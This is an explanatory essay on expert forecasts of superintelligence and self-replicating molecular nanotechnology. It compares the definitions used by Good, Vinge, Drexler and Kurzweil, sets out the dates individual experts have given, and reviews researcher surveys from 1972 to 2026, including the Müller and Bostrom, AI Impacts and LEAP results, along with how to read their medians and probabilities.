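# Expert forecasts of superintelligence and self-replicating nanotechnology: why the dates run from next year to never

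## What exactly is being forecast?

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Molecular nanotechnology means building complex products with machines that place molecules precisely. Its best-known version uses machines smaller than a living cell that copy themselves. Nobody has built either technology. Scientists, novelists and forecasters have been predicting when superintelligence will arrive since the 1960s and when molecular nanotechnology will arrive since the 1980s, and their answers range from next year to never.

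That spread comes partly from real disagreement about the world, and partly from people using the same name for different events or meaning different things by a date.

### Four AI targets

Human-level AI is the vaguest target. It is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual work, but forecasters draw the line in different places. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, mostly uses AGI for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This definition tests only performance, so a machine could meet it without being conscious, and years before any employer put it to use. Forecasts also depend heavily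 on wording. The survey medians in the review are 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation.

The idea of a machine well beyond the human level goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Read strictly, this excludes an AI that is better than every mathematician at proving theorems but cannot plan a business. The modern definition of "superintelligence" is similar but relaxes "all" to "practically every".

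An intelligence explosion is a process, so forecasts of it need a separate date. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought the first machine to surpass people in this way would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

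His argument depends on one skill, the design of machines. An AI with that skill and few others could in principle start an intelligence explosion before anyone had built human-level AI in the full sense. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a similar possibility in his 1986 book on nanotechnology. Its anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), separates "technical AI", which does engineering and science, from "social AI", which deals with human minds and might pass for a person in conversation. He thought automated engineering might well come first, because a machine that passes for a person has to mimic human knowledge as well as be intelligent. Superintelligence could also arrive with no explosion before or after it, if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

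The singularity is the broadest of the four. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), where he described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own essays, he traces his first printed use of the idea to *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The word is older, since Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of an approaching singularity in human history. Vinge believed that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity.

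That definition is partly about machines and partly about what people can foresee. Someone could expect superintelligence by 2040 and still reject the singularity because they think factories, experiments and institutions would keep change slow enough for people to follow. The definition also doesn't require AI. Vinge listed four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than AI, so his forecast of 2005 to 2030 is not only about AI.

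He also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running faster. In his example it runs a million times faster, so it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. A "strongly" superhuman mind differs in kind. To illustrate, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. He noted that most speculation is about the weak grade. Forecasts that rest mainly on the speed of computers are also about that grade.

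Popular accounts also mix in machine consciousness and the uploading of human minds. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to a magazine issue on the singularity, treats conscious machines as central to the singularity and directs most of its scorn at the hope of escaping death by uploading. A person can doubt uploading without doubting superintelligence. Drexler had already set consciousness aside in 1986, arguing that intelligent machines will affect us through what they do, whether or not people call them conscious.

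### Nanomaterials, assemblers and replicators

The word "nanotechnology" is a problem because it also covers work that already exists. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about three atoms across. Drexler recounts that researchers working on thin coatings, small particles, fine fibres and advanced transistors attracted much more interest once they called their work nanotechnology. He says his own proposal was deliberately kept out of the multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the United States launched in 2001.

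Bulk technology and molecular nanotechnology differ in their control over individual molecules. The Foresight Institute's glossary, *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*, defines bulk technology as technology that manipulates atoms and molecules in bulk rather than individually. A very thin coating can still be bulk technology, because nobody chose where each molecule went. Molecular nanotechnology means molecule-by-molecule control of both products and by-products, at low cost. A forecast of "nanotechnology by 2010" came true if the term included bulk technology such as thin coatings, but failed if it meant molecular nanotechnology.

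The assembler is the machine that would provide such control. It would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece, let a bond form, and then fetch the next molecule, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules move freely in a liquid and react wherever they happen to meet. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call the assembler's method mechanosynthesis and add that physical force could supply the energy for reactions that would not otherwise occur. They also point out that Drexler, contrary to a common exaggeration, never claimed that assemblers could build everything that could exist.

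An assembler need not be able to copy itself. The Foresight Institute defines a replicator separately, as a system that can build copies of itself when it has raw materials and energy, and its glossary also lists a "limited assembler" that makes only certain products. Drexler's original proposal, however, was for an assembler that could copy itself. Freitas and Merkle describe the 1986 device as resembling a factory smaller than a cell, with arms on the outside for building replicas.

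Drexler later dropped that part. By 2006 he was writing that there "is simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines", because desktop-sized factories full of molecular machinery would be simpler and more efficient. So someone who expects such factories by 2040 and someone who says self-replicating assemblers will never come may not disagree.

It is also unclear how much a replicator must do for itself. Drexler describes test-tube experiments by the biochemist Sol Spiegelman in which strands of RNA doubled repeatedly. The strands depended on Spiegelman for the copying enzyme and the building blocks, and with a fixed stock of enzyme their growth levelled off. The disputed forecasts concern an artificial machine that carries its own construction equipment, though Drexler expected even this machine to need specially prepared materials.

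### Why the two forecasts travelled together

Drexler expected each technology to help produce the other. Assemblers would let engineers build circuits in three dimensions with atomic precision, and he calculated that a mechanical computer with a billion bytes of storage could fit in a box a micron wide, about the size of a bacterium. Anyone who thought inadequate hardware was holding back AI therefore had reason to care about assemblers. Drexler also expected automated engineering to speed up the design of molecular tools.

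The people overlapped too. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote the foreword to Drexler's book, in which he imagined intelligent machines built from trillions of tiny processors. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose account of hardware progress Vinge relied on, reviewed the book for *Technology Review* (*Book Review*, 1986). Vinge credited Drexler with "spectacular insight" into how far technology might go, and reported that Drexler also expected superhuman intelligence in the near future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, later the best-known advocate of the singularity, endorsed the 2006 edition and saw a roadmap to fully realising Drexler's concept over "the next couple of decades". Vinge also joined Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) in debating the singularity on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

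This should lower the weight a reader gives to agreement among them. If a forecaster expects assemblers three years after superintelligence, the second date is derived from the first, and a ten-year delay in AI also delays nanotechnology by ten years. Half of the supposed link has since turned out to be unnecessary, because AI has advanced a very long way on chips made with bulk technology. The other half, that a superintelligence would quickly work out how to build assemblers, remains untested.

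### How to read a date

A single year is the least informative kind of forecast. "2045" can mean the year the forecaster thinks most likely, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, or the earliest year they would take seriously, and people often don't say which. A range helps if it comes with a probability. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, but he didn't say whether he meant a one-in-five chance or a one-in-a-hundred chance.

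Good judged the event "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which means he gave it a chance above 50 per cent by the end of 2000. His median forecast, the year by which he thought the event as likely as not, therefore fell before then. A group's median is usually the middle of its members' medians, so it can be 2047 even if hardly anyone in the group named a year near 2047.

A complete forecast is a curve, F(*t*), giving the probability that the event has happened by year *t*. The curve never falls, and it levels off below 100 per cent if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance that it happens by 2030, 40 per cent by 2050, 50 per cent by 2070 and 80 per cent by 2150, and a 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

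- Their median is 2070.
- Asked for a median on the assumption that the event happens at all, they would say 2050, because 40 is half of 80. The beliefs are the same and the headline is twenty years earlier.
- If 2030 passes without the event, the first 10 per cent drops out. Half of the remaining 90 is 45, so the new median is the year when the old curve reaches 55 per cent, which is about 2083 if the curve rises evenly from 2070 to 2150. The date has slipped by 13 years with no change of mind.
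- They have no average date, since any weight on never makes the average infinite. Had they put 60 per cent on never, they would have no median either.

If 2030 passes without the predicted event, that would not prove this forecaster wrong, because they gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether the events someone gives a 10 per cent chance happen about a tenth of the time. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates. This seems right, because someone who has to prepare for an early arrival needs to know the year by which the forecaster sees a 10 per cent chance at least as much as the median year.

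### Four ways of saying never

"Never" sometimes means impossible in principle, a claim that a single working example would refute. Vinge cites the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as respected critics of the idea of machine minds. Drexler reports that the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley called self-replicating "nanobots" impossible, although Drexler considered the machines Smalley attacked a caricature of the ones he had proposed himself.

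Others who say "never" mean that the technology is physically possible but nobody will build it. Vinge himself described such a future. If single neurons compute far more than researchers generally believed, the computers of the early 1990s might have been short of the brain's computing power by a factor of ten billion. If engineers then could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips, hardware would stall before it closed the gap. He returned to the theme in a 2007 talk, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?". This kind of "never" rests on cost and difficulty, so steady progress can gradually weaken it.

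A third group means that the event is too far off to be worth dating. IEEE Spectrum called machine consciousness "a matter of time", then remarked that a computer becoming conscious 400 years from now would hardly excite anyone who hopes to live to see it. This view belongs far to the right on a probability curve, with no weight on never. Researchers can't distinguish it from a forecast of never if their questionnaire stops at 2100.

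Finally, people may choose not to build superintelligence or self-replicating nanotechnology. Vinge thought a ban on AI would be hopeless, because each advance brings such a large advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. Drexler allowed that worldwide controls could halt the race to assemblers. His own change of mind suggests that people may also never build a tiny self-replicating machine because a desktop factory does the job better. These forecasts are about politics and demand, and people can make them true or false by acting on them.

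A National Research Council committee that reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 gave no date for it but did not rule it out. The committee concluded, in words that Drexler quotes, that its performance could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence".

The table below shows the earliest and latest dates. Each cell also names what is being forecast, since this differs between forecasts. Where a forecaster gave a number of years, that number is added to the year of writing. Recent dated forecasts for assemblers are hard to find, so the newest entries for them are two decades old.

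| Technology and period | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 1965–1993 | By 2000: ultraintelligent machine (Good, as quoted by Vinge) | 2030: greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge); never, for some critics |
| AI, 2026 | 2027: AGI (some laboratory leaders, in Sarma and colleagues) | 2116: machines able to do every occupation (survey median, in Sarma and colleagues); never, for some critics |
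| Nanotechnology, 1986 | 1996: assemblers (Drexler) | 2036: assemblers (Drexler) |
| Nanotechnology, 2003–2006 | About 2026: molecular manufacturing (Kurzweil, in Drexler) | Never: self-replicating nanobots (Smalley, in Drexler) |

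## What dates have individual experts given?

Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence by 2030, and Ray Kurzweil has long given 2029 as the year machines will match human intelligence. Most other dates from well-known scientists and technologists are decades or centuries later, and a few people don't expect it to happen at all.

### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's two dates

Vinge claimed at the start of his 1993 essay that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. He expected the event itself between 2005 and 2030. The two forecasts are easy to conflate. The blog post *Anticipating the Singularity* (2008), for example, gives 2023 as the year of the singularity if Vinge is right, and adds the longer window in brackets.

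Fifteen years later, Vinge stood by 2030, "assuming we avoid showstopping catastrophes", in the closing article of *The Singularity* (2008), a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He also granted that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasting is asking for embarrassment. His own case rested on two trends that he thought made a singularity possible, life's long drift towards greater complexity and the exponential improvement of computer hardware. He conceded that it could prevent a singularity if the brain does something other than compute, although he thought the relevant research was much broader than formal computation.

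By then he had five routes in mind, one more than in 1993. The new one, which he called Digital Gaia, was a worldwide network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects that becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Each extra route gives the forecast another way to come true but also makes it harder to judge. Vinge thought that if humanity and its networks together became the superhuman being, people would have plenty of room to argue about whether the singularity had happened. So 2030 could pass without agreement on whether he was right.

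Other writers have made Vinge's date sound firmer than it was. In the same issue, the science journalist John Horgan wrote that, according to Vinge, the singularity would come "no later than 2030". Vinge had said only that he would be surprised if it came later.

Kurzweil has given dates for two events, and the earlier date is 2029. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009), a report from that year's Singularity Summit in New York, describes his prediction that machines will surpass human intelligence by then. In 2017 he said that by 2029 computers would match and then quickly exceed people in the areas where people were still ahead. The publisher's description of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* also says that AI will pass the human level by the end of the decade, and that it will then become superintelligent during the 2030s.

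Kurzweil's second date, 2045, is for the singularity, by which he means something other than superintelligence. According to the same description, people will by then be able to connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. Anyone who quotes 2045 as his date for superintelligence is placing it at least six years too late. The date is also approximate. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson understood the claim in Kurzweil's earlier book to be 2045 "or somewhere around then". Aaronson himself thought superintelligent AI was possible a century from then, but not quite as likely as people in his circles supposed.

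Kurzweil kept his forecast of 2029 for at least fifteen years, as the date went from twenty years away to five. That is to his credit in one respect, because a forecast that always stays twenty years away can never be proved wrong. But he could have kept the date either because his method is sound or because he was unwilling to update. His method depends heavily on trends in computer hardware, which need separate treatment.

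### What ten technologists answered in 2008

Glenn Zorpette, who edited the 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum, took a side in its introduction. He wrote that the emperor had no clothes, and that a timetable of 25 years or less grossly overestimated how fast technology progresses. But the magazine invited articles from half a dozen people and, with a few exceptions, chose authors who had not publicly embraced or rejected the singularity.

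The magazine also asked ten prominent people whether and when the singularity would occur, and whether machines would become conscious. Only three expected a singularity within 70 years (by 2078), according to a blog post summarising the issue, also titled *The Singularity* (2008). Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, answered, "There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity."

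| Respondent | When will it occur? | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| John Casti, builder of computer simulations of complex systems | Within 70 years | The idea is sound and only the time frame is in question |
| Eric Hahn, software entrepreneur | Within 70 years | Better health and education for existing people would be a bigger advance |
| Jim Fruchterman, founder of the social enterprise Benetech | Within 70 years | A major shift in the rate of technological change is plausible |
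| Gordon Bell, computer designer at Microsoft | No date within 70 years | Basically supports the notion but has trouble seeing the specific steps |
| Esther Dyson, technology investor | No date within 70 years | The singularity that interests her will come from biology |
| Gordon Moore, cofounder of Intel | Not for a long time, if ever | Human development involved much more than intellect |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Probably not in the next couple of centuries | It might happen someday |
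| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing and Numenta | Never, if it means runaway growth in intelligence | People will build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly |
| T. J. Rodgers, chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor | Does not believe in it | People will keep getting smarter without one |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | Sees no reason to believe in it | Being able to imagine it is no evidence that it is likely |

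Counting these answers as three in favour and seven against would misrepresent them. Hawkins rejected the singularity but expected machines to become more intelligent than people. Moore's comparison of machines with people included fingers and bodies as well as intelligence. He did not see machines closing the overall gap "even if we get them so they're intellectually more capable than humans", so his answer doesn't rule out superintelligence either. Fruchterman counts as one of the three early votes, but he was calling a change in the pace of technology plausible, and that could happen without machines becoming more intelligent than people.

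Several contributors to the rest of the issue expected the event to come late because they were thinking about the brain. Gerry Rubin, who directed a project to map the fruit fly's brain, called the fly a 20-year problem and thought that solving it would take science about one-fifth of the way to understanding the human mind. At a steady pace, the whole task would take a century, until roughly 2108. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi expected conscious machines eventually, but said researchers were a very long way from knowing how to build one. These are estimates of how long it will take to understand or reproduce the brain, so they predict when superintelligence will arrive only if engineers have to do that first.

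The roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, gave the most checkable answer in the issue, because readers can test his list of required abilities one by one. He wrote that any true AGI would need at least a two-year-old's object recognition, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He thought a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred, which means anywhere from 2018 to 2108. He strongly suspected that an AI with recognisably human cognition and consciousness would not arrive before 2030.

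Brooks's and Vinge's statements about 2030 could both hold, though they seem to conflict. That would happen if an AI outthinks everybody by then and people still dispute whether it is conscious.

### The same question in 2017

Nine years later, IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) put a similar question to another group, asking when we would have computers as capable as the brain. The table gives the main answers about timing, with calendar years counted from 2017 where the person gave a number of years.

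| Respondent | Answer | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | By 2029 | 2029 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | "Soon" | None given |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Within a small number of decades seems credible, with great uncertainty both ways | None given |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | It could still be 20 to 50 years | 2037 to 2067 |
| Martine Rothblatt, founder of a transhumanist movement | In the 21st century | By 2100 |
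| Robin Hanson, economist | Within a century or so with brain emulations, two to four centuries without | About 2117, or 2217 to 2417 |
| Rodney Brooks | Well over 100 years, maybe many hundred | After 2117 |

Almost everyone answered a slightly different question. Schmidhuber's "soon" referred to cheap devices with the raw computing power of a brain, and he didn't say there when they would have a brain's skills. Marcus had in mind machines that read, comprehend and reason about new situations as fluently as people do. Ruchir Puri of IBM, who offered no date beyond "a while", counted caring and empathy among the requirements. Brooks reworded the question before answering it, to ask about computers or robots recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans. He gave 50 to 100 years for a machine at the level of a dog.

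Hanson's forecast is the only one in the table that splits into two cases, depending on whether people manage to build a brain emulation, a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. He expects human-level machines within a century or so if they succeed, and a wait at least twice as long if they don't. Brooks, in an essay on the future of robotics, gave a reason to expect slow progress on emulation. Hundreds of people have worked for thirty years on the nervous system of one small worm, which has 302 neurons, and a project to simulate the worm from the bottom up is not yet halfway done. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons. He advised anyone who hopes to upload themselves to put off dying for another couple of centuries. This is a good argument against early emulation, but a weak one against early AI that isn't modeled on a real brain.

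Brooks seemed more pessimistic in the second round than in the first. In 2008 his range ended at about 2108, and in 2017 it began after 2117. Some of that shift may be because he added consciousness to the target.

### Where the two edges stand in 2026

The earliest dates now come from people who run AI companies. Sarma and colleagues report that some laboratory leaders expect AGI by 2027, within about a year. AGI falls short of superintelligence, so these forecasts are only roughly comparable with Vinge's and Kurzweil's.

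| Made in | By | Date and target | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | 2005 to 2030, would be surprised by a date outside it: greater-than-human intelligence | 12 to 37 |
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 2029: machines surpass human intelligence | 20 |
| 2017 | Kurzweil | 2029: machines match, then quickly exceed, people | 12 |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | End of the decade: AI exceeds the human level | About 5 |
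| 2026 | Some laboratory leaders | 2027: AGI | About 1 |

The last column falls from decades to a year, nearly all of it because time has passed since Vinge and Kurzweil gave their dates. The laboratory leaders have brought those dates forward by only two or three years. The range of people making such forecasts has changed much more. Even a conference for enthusiasts was divided in 2009. Kurzweil gave 2029, but Forbes reported that others expected the crossing to take another 40 to 100 years, which means 2049 to 2109. At that time, the people who expected it before 2030 were mainly Vinge, a novelist, and Kurzweil, an inventor. They now include laboratory leaders with the staff and computers to attempt it.

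Some critics still say never, so the late end of the range hasn't moved, but individuals can still move away from it, as Douglas Hofstadter has. In 2008 he doubted that the singularity would come in the next couple of centuries. In a later interview, transcribed as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he described people handing the baton to more intelligent successors. He said he could have accepted that over hundreds of years, but it was happening "over a period of a few years", and he found this terrifying because it was overturning everything he used to believe.

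I would be wrong to treat one man's reversal as a trend among sceptics.

  

Still, his change of mind carries more weight than a new date from someone who always expected an early arrival, because he gave up a view he had held for decades and disliked his new one.

### How much weight the dates can bear

The most common suspicion about early dates is that they express a wish. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, the sceptic Michael Shermer wrote that he is suspicious whenever a soothsayer places the biggest event in history within the soothsayer's own lifetime, and that for once he would like to hear someone predict it for 2525 or 7510. Zorpette made the same complaint about people who hope to escape death by uploading. The suspicion is fair for Kurzweil, who according to the 2008 issue believed he might just live to see computers far smarter than people. But it doesn't explain why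 someone like Hofstadter, who dreads the event, would expect it soon. Very late dates have a different weakness, since a person who says "many hundred years" won't live to see whether the forecast was right.

Forecasters' financial interests are another reason for caution. A laboratory leader who forecasts AGI by 2027 is also talking to investors and possible recruits. Kurzweil had a book and a film to promote in 2008. The 2009 summit charged $498 for a weekend ticket, and one of its speakers, the investor Peter Thiel, had given more than $100,000 to the institute that organised it. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. When Brooks said in 2017 that human-level machines were more than a century away, he chaired a robot company. In the same answer, he predicted that most baby boomers would have robotic devices in their homes within 20 years. These interests don't make any of the dates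 wrong, but they are a reason to examine the reasoning behind each one.

The experts usually gave no reasons for their dates. Neither of the magazine's tables of answers includes probabilities, so nobody can tell whether Marcus felt sure of his range of 20 to 50 years or was making a rough guess. Editors also chose the respondents, and editors who want a lively spread of opinion have little reason to pick ten people who agree. The figure of three out of ten in 2008 is therefore almost no evidence of what share of computer scientists held that view. Moore was unusually frank about the basis for his answer. He called himself a sceptic, said he did not expect this kind of thing for a long time at least, and added, "I don't know why I feel that way."

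## What do surveys of researchers and forecasters find?

Surveyors try to write to a whole group, such as everyone who published at a particular conference, instead of hand-picking respondents as the magazine did. The magazine's dates came without probabilities, but most surveyors ask for the years by which each respondent sees a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI. In surveys since 2012, the 50 per cent year has mostly fallen between 2040 and 2061. Dates for superintelligence itself are rare, because surveyors have usually asked only how soon it would follow human-level AI.

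### Polls before 2012

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how many years remained before computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the answers as a graph. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that nobody answered 5 years, 1 per cent answered 10 years, 17 per cent 20 years, 19 per cent 50 years and 25 per cent more than 50 years. Those figures add up to only 62, so they may be head counts instead of percentages. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that a majority answered 50 years or more, which fits 44 people out of 67 better than 44 per cent. If the figures are head counts, most of the group expected human-level machines in 2022 or later.

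In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the workshop that launched the field of AI. The attendees included all the living participants of the original workshop, other prominent researchers, graduate students and a few theoreticians. They voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never", and the other 23 expected it by 2056.

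People at conferences devoted to building AGI gave far earlier dates. In 2009, 21 attendees at one such conference gave even odds that a machine would pass the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation) by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045. In 2011, 35 attendees at a conference on machine intelligence, which drew many of the same people, gave 2050 for human-level AI. The gap more likely reflects who was surveyed than progress in AI, which was too small between 2006 and 2009 to explain it.

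### From human level to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers, dealt with this by polling four groups with different outlooks. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent the same questionnaire to 549 people and received 170 replies. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The later AI Impacts surveys used a more demanding definition, in which HLMI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

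The years in the table are each group's medians. The last two columns give the median probability that superintelligence follows HLMI within 2 years and within 30 years.

| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Two AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
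| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on people from the AGI conferences, who were the most likely to reply and supplied 42 per cent of the answers. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as 2040 to 2050, which is fairer. Respondents from the philosophy conference mostly did no technical work and often doubted claims of easy progress, but their median was only two years from that of the most cited authors.

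Respondents could also tick "never" instead of naming a year. Two did so for the 10 per cent year (1.2 per cent), seven for the 50 per cent year (4.1 per cent) and 28 for the 90 per cent year (16.5 per cent). Those 28 saw more than a 10 per cent chance that HLMI would never arrive, but did not necessarily expect that outcome. Only the two who ticked "never" for the 10 per cent year put the chance of HLMI ever arriving below 10 per cent. Müller and Bostrom left all the "never" answers out of the averages, so 2075 is somewhat too early as a summary of the whole group's 90 per cent year.

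In the same data, 17.8 per cent of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in a list of research approaches. That is about four times the share who ticked "never" when asked by what year the odds would be even, so many respondents either gave a year for something they thought no method would help to bring about, or skipped the question about dates.

On superintelligence, respondents estimated how likely it was that, if HLMI existed, machines would soon afterwards greatly surpass every human in most professions. The medians were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Someone who held all the overall medians, and thought the length of this step didn't depend on when it began, would give superintelligence at least a 37 per cent chance by 2070 (75 per cent of the 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2040) and at least 67 per cent by 2105. With the medians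 of the most cited authors, the same calculation gives at least 25 per cent by 2080 and at least 45 per cent by 2100. These are minimums because they leave out cases where HLMI comes later and superintelligence follows quickly.

The field's top technical researchers gave much the same date for HLMI as the other respondents but were far less sure of what would come next. Individual answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points on the thirty-year question, which used a scale of 0 to 100.

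### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, using nearly identical questions. Katja Grace leads the surveys. Her team writes to everyone who recently published at leading AI research venues and whose address it can find, rather than relying on the attendees of a particular conference. It asks them to estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

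The table gives the years by which HLMI and full automation of labour are each forecast to have a 50 per cent chance of arriving. Full automation of labour means that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Answers collected | Respondents | HLMI | Years ahead | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
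| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says 1,634 researchers were surveyed in 2016, so about 22 per cent replied. The results of the fourth round came out only in September 2026, and the figures for it here come from the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, which gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 survey.

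Not every respondent saw every question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about occupations. Grace's team averaged the individual probability curves, so 2047 is the year the average curve reaches 50 per cent. Nobody has fully explained why the dates for occupations are so much later than those for HLMI.

The HLMI date barely moved for six years, then dropped by 13 years in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace and colleagues found that a drop this large among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 times. They also invited people from six venues instead of two, but that doesn't explain the drop, because people from the four new venues gave much the same answers as the rest. The date for a 10 per cent chance of HLMI moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

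Forecasts of narrower achievements hardly changed over the same period. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, including folding laundry and writing a song good enough for the Top 40. The expected dates moved earlier by one year on average, though 11 of the 32 moved later. Part of the contrast arises because respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left little room for earlier dates. But it also suggests that many researchers revised their general sense of how fast AI was moving without much changing their views on particular skills.

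Expert surveys began to shift clearly toward earlier dates only after the summer of 2022. Sarma and colleagues describe a consistent shift that starts from Müller and Bostrom's date around mid-century, but the 2016 survey gave a later date than that, though for a harder target. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), doesn't fit their description either. Researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, in line with other surveys of the period, while those who had also taken part in 2016 moved as a group from 2062 to 2076.

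The 2042 figure comes from answers respondents gave in December 2024, 21 months before publication, so it doesn't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

Grace's team also asked how likely it is that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist two years and thirty years after HLMI. The median for two years was 10 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For thirty years it was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in the two later rounds. This is a stricter target than Müller and Bostrom's, which covered only most professions, and the answers were close to those of the most cited authors in their survey. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but both medians stayed the same, so researchers had not become more confident that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level machines.

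Respondents thought faster technological change in general was more likely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reports a median chance of 20 per cent for explosive technological improvement worldwide within two years of HLMI. The middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 50 per cent. The median stayed at 20 per cent in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. For improvement on that scale within thirty years, the median was 80 per cent.

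### A panel of experts and superforecasters

Grace's team compiles a new list of people for each survey, so the forecast date may shift because the respondents are different as well as because researchers have changed their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a standing group every month. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Members of the public also take part, as do superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions.

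The latest dates for AGI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

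| Group | Agreement that AGI exists before 2100 | If so, 25% by | If so, 50% by | If so, 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 80% | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Median superforecaster | 80% | Not reported | 2047 | Not reported |

All the years are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100. The other 20 per cent includes the possibilities that AGI never arrives, that it arrives in the next century, and that it arrives but half the panel refuses to recognise it.

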